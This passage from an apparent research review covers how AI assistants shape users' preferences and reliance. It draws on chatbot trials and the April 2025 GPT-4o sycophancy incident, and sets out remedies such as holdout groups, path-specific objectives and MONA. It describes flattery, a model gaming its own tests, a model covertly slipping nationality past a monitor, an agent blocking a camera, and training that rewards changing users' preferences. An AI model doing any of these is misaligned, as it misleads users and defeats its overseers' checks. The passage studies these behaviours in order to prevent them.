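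Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little over the month, but holidays or the season could explain these changes.

In the companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of loneliness, affection, dependence and similar states, collected 4,076 survey responses, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

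Most of these heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most people's rates stayed level or fell during the study, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the rise.

Average forecasts will therefore give little information about the people most at risk. If 2% of users become 20 points more dependent and nobody else changes, the average rises by only 0.4 points, and a penalty on the average will hardly affect training.

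### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, using five versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user's life. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether the topics were emotional or political and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation, and the researchers surveyed them a month later.

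| Outcome in the four-week trial, in points out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

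Reliance here meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. The topic affected reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. The topic's effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which is direct evidence that reliance built up over sessions.

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, they became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with warm versions, although much of that increase came in the last week, when the trial was about to finish. A model that inferred preferences from the engagement ratings would show a declining preference for warm chatbots, even though the same people's intention to seek AI companionship had increased.

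That last result is the clearest evidence in these trials of a change in what people want. The change depended on repetition, so an ordinary one-session test would have missed it. In the second trial, a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on the same intention a month later.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. That is below the 28% expected by chance if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warm versions and emotional topics were compared with cold versions and political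 topics.

Several expected effects did not appear. A month with a warm version made no measurable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). Memory of earlier conversations mostly had no detectable effect, though people noticed it. People assigned emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people in the single-conversation trial. This suggests that emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

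Attachment and appeal peaked at half the maximum warmth setting, which is close to the warmth of models that companies already sell. In a separate test of 100 models from 2023 to 2025, warmth increased over time, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting a little over a quarter of the maximum.

### Taking the assistant away

Studies from 2026 have tested related claims with different designs from these trials. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new ChatGPT messages. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

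Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, and those who had given up AI also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Giving up AI had no detectable effect on their emotional state, their general well-being or the time they spent working.

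The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This fits a habit that builds up over time, which a model would miss if it measured reliance only by current daily use.

These results call for caution. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI much less, but among those who shared their records, the difference in actual use was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues also did not test whether participants who felt more competent performed better.

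*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to fictional personas, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information with them. Those who had started out seeking companionship later used them more intensively. Continued heavy use was associated with less time spent with others in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The results show a self-reinforcing pattern but don't establish its cause, because the study had no random assignment and nearly two-thirds of the sample was missing from the second survey.

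*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports contrasting results from a smaller trial, in which 183 people were assigned to spend 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Some apparent dependence on chatbots may therefore result from doing anything pleasant every day.

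### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model shows how a company's tests can miss reliance. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

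The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles lowering λ in the manipulation penalty more than leaving out a variable, because the main signal did respond to sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

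None of OpenAI's release tests for the update measured sycophancy, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. The update did well on standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and in a small A/B test that measured users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

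In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This matches Kirk and colleagues' later finding that early ratings overstate the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, endorsement from the chatbot made people more inclined to return, which suggests that measuring usage would have been no safer.

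The case is good evidence that a model can do well on both measures of approval and standard tests and still be withdrawn by its developer. It provides no evidence that the update made anyone dependent, because the new version was in general use for only a few days and OpenAI did not report measuring users' reliance or preferences before and after the update.

### When relying on an assistant is reasonable

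People defer to doctors, accountants and maps, usually to their benefit. Someone who checks every recommendation from a better-informed adviser wastes time and may make worse decisions. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not in itself disempowering, and say that losing a skill need not be either. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. On their account, the loss matters when the skill is part of seeing the world accurately, judging what one values or acting on those values.

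Navigation is an easy case because the traveller can see whether they have arrived. A person who has stopped judging for themselves whether a friend treated them badly has no such check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, so researchers can't identify overreliance by counting the mistakes a person copied.

The results on well-being fit both sides of the dispute over reliance. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots neither improved nor damaged people's health over a month, and Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit in their trial of personal advice. Defenders of reliance can point to how little harm the researchers found, while critics can reply that people came to want, or act on, something that did them no measurable good.

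A stronger concern is that reliance which is reasonable today leaves a person exposed if the adviser changes. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for good reasons on 23 April 2025 had a more flattering adviser two days later, and OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance. Patients can usually get a second opinion on a doctor's advice, but a user who has dropped every other source may not notice that they need one.

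Chat logs do not contain the measurements needed to separate harmful reliance from harmless reliance. Researchers could get them by randomly assigning access to an assistant for several months and testing people's unaided judgement before and after. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and the longer ones examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it.

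With participants' consent, researchers could also lower the quality of advice on minor matters and see who notices. People who rely on an assistant because it is good should rely on it less when it gets worse. For decisions with no correct answer, participants could write down what they care about before they start using the assistant. Months later, they could say whether the decisions they made with it fit that record and whether they still endorse the record. Writing it beforehand matters because months with the assistant could change what people remember having cared about.

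Taking the assistant away, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows what people do without it and whom they turn to. Like studies of people who leave Facebook, it doesn't show what users would have been like if they had never started. A user who cancelled the local paper after adopting the assistant, for example, may be worse informed when the assistant is removed than before they first tried it. Comparing such users with new users randomly assigned to start or wait would reveal that difference. People who have not yet adopted an assistant are still easy to find for such a trial.

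None of these measurements would show directly whether reliance multiplies later influence. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to a month of daily use or a single session, give both groups the same slanted summary, and compare how far their opinions move.

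## Ways to limit influence through omitted channels

A trial with volunteers can measure one channel at a time. An operator could also randomly vary messages in its everyday service and use the results to add the missing variable to its preference-dynamics model. Other remedies, which leave that model unchanged, include taking a choice away from the system, surveying users afterwards, and changing what training rewards.

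### Adding variables and randomising delivery

Adding delivery to the model doesn't help much if past data tangle it with content. When editors have sent nearly every one-sided article pressingly, there are few neutral ones to compare. Randomising separates the two. For each article, the news assistant picks neutral or pressing delivery by coin toss and records the result. The readers who get each version then differ only by chance in mood, politics and everything else, including things the operator has never recorded. For an article x, the effect of pressing delivery is therefore the difference between two averages:

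$$\hat{b}(x) = \overline{\text{shift}}(x, \text{pressing}) - \overline{\text{shift}}(x, \text{neutral})$$

In the four-option example, this gives 6 for the balanced article and 3 for the one-sided one. The model has to keep those two numbers apart. A simpler model that assumes pressing adds the same shift to every article, fitted to equal numbers of all four options, makes these predictions:

| Article and delivery | Reward | True shift | Simpler model's prediction | Reward minus prediction |
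|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, neutral | 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| Balanced, pressing | 7 | 6 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| One-sided, neutral | 8 | 4 | 3.25 | 4.75 |
| One-sided, pressing | 7.5 | 7 | 7.75 | −0.25 |

With λ = 1, the system stops pressing but goes back to sending the one-sided article. With a separate estimate for each article, it sends the balanced article neutrally. Separate estimates require more participants, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

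Health researchers call this design a *micro-randomised trial* because it randomises at every decision rather than once per person. The trial behind HeartSteps used this design and led to the HeartSteps dosage variable. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with an AI, and after each session the system assigned one of four review conditions with equal probability, regardless of earlier assignments. Students chose when to practise, so the number and timing of the randomisations differed between them. This flexible timing would suit a chat assistant, which mostly acts when a user opens a conversation.

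The design works best for effects that appear soon after each message. If everyone gets a mixture of tones for six months, nobody can trace a user's growing reliance to one tone. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) had a similar problem. The same users talked to versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot that differed in empathy, and talking to one version may have affected how they saw the next. Only 13 users completed the study. To study channels that act slowly, the operator has to give each person one version for weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

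Sample size is less of an obstacle for a large company. A trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. That is 400 people per group for an effect as large as autocomplete's (d = 0.2) and 40,000 for an effect as small as the one in Facebook's emotion experiment (d = 0.02). But these people must report what they want, and survey answers are much harder to collect than clicks.

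The ethical problem is harder to avoid, because to learn how much pressure in messages changes people, the operator has to pressure some people it could have left alone. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout. Facebook did not ask for specific consent before hiding emotional posts in 2012. An operator could randomise only among deliveries it already uses, which would expose nobody to anything new, but it would then learn little about deliveries that later training might produce.

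A recommender system can also learn from messages sent as experiments, or even as safeguards. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed a random group of users clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which learned from the reminders that some users liked celebrity videos and then showed those users more of them.

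The news assistant could go wrong in the same way. If the operator randomised pressing messages for a month, the records would include extra openings, and the assistant could learn from them to use pressing messages in the next round of training. The operator would need to keep those records out of the reward, or add delivery to the penalty before using them.

Randomisation also shows only the effects of features that someone thought to vary. An operator can't randomise whether a user has an anxious week, but it could ask users about anxiety and check whether anxious users react more strongly to an alarming tone. Varying one user's messages also doesn't show how the user's sister is affected. To measure that, the operator would have to randomise whole towns or households and survey people who don't use the assistant.

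### Taking the choice away from the system

An operator can close a channel without measuring its influence by holding the relevant feature constant. The news assistant might send every summary at half past seven, in a set format and an even tone. Training then can't favour more insistent delivery, because the system can't vary its timing, format or tone.

Deployed systems already work under restrictions like this. *It felt more real* (2025) describes a pilot of MiWaves, a health-messaging programme in which a learning algorithm personalised how likely a participant was to receive a message at a given time, but not what the message said. Participants gave the convenience of the timing an average rating of 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 3, and had mixed opinions of the content. The news assistant needs the opposite restriction. Without a comparison group that received messages with personalised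 content, we can't tell from the ratings how much less useful the restriction made the messages.

Giving an assistant a cooler tone may have only a small downside. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, warm chatbots were more engaging than cold ones but scored only 0.22 points higher out of 100 for helpfulness (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29). A cooler assistant would lose some appeal and perhaps some customers, but people would find it about as useful. Limiting an assistant to fixed wording would have a larger downside. Templates work for weather alerts, but people use an assistant largely because it can write a new sentence for each question.

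These limits can also be hard to enforce, because users can talk a language model out of an operator's instruction to stay neutral. Kirk and colleagues set warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity, partly because participants' instructions were less likely to override that adjustment. A looser restriction is to let the model write several versions and have a second model pick one. Reward models used this way roughly halved AI's exaggeration of writers' opinions, but this approach requires someone to have noticed the distortion and collected ratings of it.

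Restricting a feature stops the system from optimising it, but the feature still affects users. A summary always sent at 7:30 may build a habit better than one sent at irregular times. Training may also teach the system to influence users through whatever it can still vary. In one case, filtering out lies about bookings left a model that talked users out of their trips.

The company can also continue the optimisation itself. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, reports that platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. If staff test twenty templates and keep the one that users open most, they have done themselves the optimisation that the restriction was meant to prevent.

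### Measuring people instead of forecasting them

A *holdout group* is a random set of users who keep an older or plainer version of a product while everyone else gets the new one. If the operator surveys both groups after six months, any difference in what they want includes the effects of wording, timing, mood, reliance and channels nobody has thought of, even if no model represents them.

Many of the survey questions researchers need already exist. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, review established questionnaires on values, attachment, loneliness and dependence on chatbots. Researchers can also ask people about a preference directly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share their feelings with an AI or a person. In two short experiments, participants who had just shared their feelings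 with an AI became more likely to choose an AI next time. The researchers then designed a month-long study with OpenAI to examine whether daily use changes that preference.

A language model could estimate the same traits more cheaply from users' messages, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are at best weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. The estimates would also depend on the operator's logs, which surveys are supposed to avoid.

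#### How sensitive a holdout comparison is

A field experiment from November 2026 illustrates the effort involved. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant.

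Weekly surveys with a single question never detected a difference. A final survey that asked 2,566 people three questions found a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely significant. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. At the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, a study would need about 5,600 final surveys for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.034 shift in a standard two-sided test.

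They also knew which opinion to ask about and which way the assistant was pushing. An operator looking for unknown influence would have to ask about many subjects, and opinions on some of them would differ between the groups by chance.

The small effect is reassuring, because covert persuasion on one policy seems to have few opportunities in ordinary use. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the persuasion group had encountered the topic. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, 40% never did. This lack of opportunities limits an assistant pushing a particular message more than it limits one trained for engagement, which can use any subject the user brings up.

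Outside researchers can run such comparisons without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people over six months. Taken together, five alternative ranking methods reduced hostility between supporters of the two American parties by 0.027 standard deviations compared with unaltered feeds. The extension could not change feeds in phone apps, and survey responses fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 in the last round.

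#### Why the results arrive late and don't identify a cause

Some effects change direction over time. According to the workshop report, when Facebook began sending a random group of users only their more relevant notifications, those users spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. Workshop participants considered such reversals rare, and in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. But these results concern product use, and nobody has a similar record for what users want.

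Experiments typically last between three days and three months, so platforms predict long-run effects from short-run measures called *surrogates*. The standard method assumes that the whole long-run effect passes through those measures, which is false when a channel is omitted. The user who still opens eight summaries in ten but has dropped the local paper would have a normal short-run score. Optimising a surrogate can also stop it from predicting the long-run effect. One participant described a team that knows engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and so sends a notification every seven days. The workshop concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment.

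Even a long experiment measures only the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long-running tests are "stacked", meaning staff keep adding changes to the new version while the test runs. If users of the new version end up more hostile to the new homes, the cause might be the tone, the schedule, a new voice or some combination. Training has the same difficulty, because one survey score after six months and a thousand messages gives a learning system almost no information about which message to change.

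A study without a suitable comparison group can't attribute a change to the product. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful as the sessions went on, but this happened in every experimental group. The effects of amount of use are similarly hard to establish when it isn't randomised, as in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the updated report of that trial found no significant effects of the voices and topics that the trial did randomise.

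Spillover can also hide influence from a holdout comparison, as it does from a shorter A/B test.

#### Following people off the platform

An operator could also ask users to reassess the assistant's advice after they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that does this. After a conversation about a trip, for example, BITE asks the user to rate the assistant's answers. If it later detects a booking confirmation in the user's email, it asks whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether the user would change the rating.

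In a two-week test of BITE, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. Trust ratings changed most often, usually downwards, and people said they had checked other sources in the meantime. The test shows that the tool works, but eight people are too few to establish how common such regret is. BITE also measures what people think of the answer rather than what they want, though the same prompt could cover both.

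Collecting data like these is intrusive. BITE keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the part between the conversation and the later event. People who agree to share it may differ from those who refuse. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations.

### Removing the reward for changing people

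Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train a system so that it gains nothing from changing its users' preferences. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if designers find it hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate interference with it could easily do harm. Their method neither rewards nor penalises changes to the delicate part, and it ignores any reward the system obtains through them.

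In an example that illustrates the method, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gets it there too late and earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short route, and ordinary training teaches it to do that.

A path-specific objective scores each plan as though the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. In that calculation, pushing the person doesn't clear the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the calculation then starts from a clear path.

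#### What a missing arrow does

Researchers draw such situations as graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. For the news assistant, one arrow runs from the summary to article openings, because a good summary leads the user to open the article. Another runs from the summary to the user's preferences, and a third from preferences to later openings. A system can have an incentive to control preferences only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through preferences, to its reward. Deleting the arrow from the summary to preferences breaks that chain.

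The deletion happens only in the calculation that training uses:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward} \mid \text{action } a,\ \text{preferences } Z_{\bar{a}}\right]$$

Here $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the preferences the user would have had if the system had taken a default action $\bar{a}$, such as sending nothing. The score estimates how many openings a summary would get over the next month from a reader whose preferences developed as if the summary had never been sent. Sending the summary may still change the actual reader's preferences.

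Unlike a content-only penalty, a path-specific score doesn't require the designer to list the ways a summary can change preferences, because the calculation cuts all of them at once, including wording and timing. But it still counts any reward that delivery earns directly. In the four-option example, pressing delivery raises the reward of the balanced article from 5 to 7. Suppose altered preferences add 2.5 and annoyance subtracts 0.5. The path-specific score is then 4.5, so the system chooses the neutral summary, which scores 5. If altered preferences instead add 1.5 and urgency itself adds 0.5, the score is 5.5. The system then chooses pressing delivery, and the reader's preferences still shift by 6 as a side effect.

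#### Drift without an incentive

The method is therefore safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them seldom do harm. Their own test shows that preferences can be unstable. They simulated recommenders serving ten types of user with ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who received good recommendations visited more often. At intervals, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful.

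The researchers tried three versions of the objective. One held preferences at their current values, one forecast them with a simple rule, and one simulated them under a recommender that chose at random. All three slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. But preferences kept drifting, even under a completely random policy, because simulated users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender repeats the topics a user already likes, so it causes faster drift whether or not it is rewarded for doing so.

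A real assistant would be harder to train this way. The designer has to decide which variables belong in the graph, and if preferences are the only variable treated as delicate, training still rewards the assistant when its user cancels the local paper. When the interaction lasts more than one step, experiments alone can't identify how much reward passes through preferences, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. If the simulator takes only content as input, it gives an article the same score however the assistant delivers it.

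Carroll and colleagues raise a different objection with the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unaided and would hate being one. An objective that judges outcomes by the ambitions he would have kept without the system favours making him a poet and keeping him one, although he would then rate each step at −10. The system changes Derek because becoming a poet satisfies his old preferences, so ignoring the reward from his new preferences doesn't prevent this.

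### Training for the next step only

If influencing users increases a system's later rewards, a designer could train the system to count only the next reward. The news assistant would then get no reward from a habit that takes three months to form.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this short horizon with a judge who estimates how useful each action will be later. The system chooses the action that maximises

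$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and $r^A$ is the judge's approval. The judge must not base that approval on what actually happens afterwards. The system can still make long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the judge in advance.

In one of three tests, a language model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced correct checks that were so easy almost any program would pass them. Training with *MONA* earned less measured reward but produced programs that did better on independent checks. In the other two tests, MONA prevented a model from covertly passing an applicant's nationality past a monitor in a loan decision, and a simple simulated agent from blocking a camera so that it could score twice. None of the tests involved changing a person's preferences.

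The method can't correct an action that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and another is an urgently worded summary that the user opens the same night. The system also still has an incentive to mislead the judge. If the judge is the user, who rates each reply after reading it, that incentive is close to the one the method was meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of performance and don't recommend the method for today's systems.

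A short horizon can even encourage influence by hiding its later harm, as in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. The workshop report describes a similar result from a Facebook test in which a random group of users had feeds with fewer quality controls. The controls on clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years, so a system that counted only the first month would have favored the clickbait.

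It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. In the recommender simulation above, regularly copying successful recommenders rewarded gradual changes in users. A company may also reward such changes if it retrains its assistant every month on clicks from people whom the previous version has changed.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* would put a ceiling on influence. It compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀ at each time t:

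$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here θ is the person's preference state and d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

B is the total influence budget. The sum depends on both the size of a change and how long it lasts, so a small shift that persists can use more of the budget than a large one that soon fades. Unlike a penalty, a ceiling cannot be outweighed by extra engagement. With B = 0, the rule resembles an objective that Carroll and colleagues considered, which forbids any departure from how preferences would develop naturally. They warned that this objective might leave a system able to do little or nothing.

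The second condition is supposed to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline at any moment. A system could shift preferences by the full δ_max in a single day. Limiting speed would require a bound on the change in Δ from one step to the next. Averaging before measuring the distance also lets shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so they don't count toward δ_max.

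Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance, the baseline or the size of the budget, and they report no test. Their equations do include presentation as a variable separate from the system's task, and Kanwal and Tran assign control of it to designers and institutions. The boundary between presentation and task is hard to draw when an assistant writes its own sentences.

Whether a limit on preference shift covers an unrecorded channel depends on how the shift is estimated. A content-only model would predict no shift from a pressing summary of the balanced article, so a system with a limit of 3 on the predicted shift would send that summary and cause a true shift of 6. For preferences that nobody can observe, the paper suggests comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation. The operator could show the same ten neutrally worded headlines to regular users and a holdout group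 each month. If 40% of regular users and 25% of the holdout group pick a story against the new homes, the gap is 15 percentage points, whatever caused it.

But that test measures influence only across a group, and only after it has happened. Each person experiences only one of the two policies, so an influence budget for an individual would still depend on a forecast. The test would also miss changes that appear only when someone is anxious, and changes in people other than the user, such as the user's sister.

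### Which omissions each remedy covers

| Remedy | Framing and timing | Emotional state and reliance | Spillover and off-platform effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables and randomising delivery | Identifies the effect of each feature the operator varies | Needs surveys of users' states, and months of fixed assignment for reliance | Needs randomised groups and surveys outside the platform |
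| Restricting the system's choices | Stops optimisation of the fixed feature but leaves its constant effect | Limits some causes, though habits can still form | Mostly uncovered |
| Holdout groups and follow-up | Registers the combined effect without its cause | Registers lasting changes if the survey asks about them | Can register users' off-platform behaviour, but spillover blurs the comparison |
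| Path-specific objectives | Ignore reward gained through preferences but keep direct reward | Cover only states that the designer lists as delicate | Cover other people only if the graph includes them |
| Short-horizon training | Leaves immediate gains, such as tonight's opening | Removes the reward for slow reliance but not for quick changes of mood | Removes the reward for delayed returns |
| Influence budget | Covers them if the operator measures the distance, but not if a content-only model forecasts it | Depends on what the measurement includes | Depends on whom the measurement includes |

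An operator can learn more from a holdout group by comparing it with the model's forecast. If the model predicts no shift and the survey finds a shift of 6, the difference is a rough estimate of the influence the model missed. The difference may instead come from chance or a badly estimated effect of content. To find out, the operator could hold the articles constant, randomise the most likely features, such as tone and time of day, and see how much of the difference they explain.
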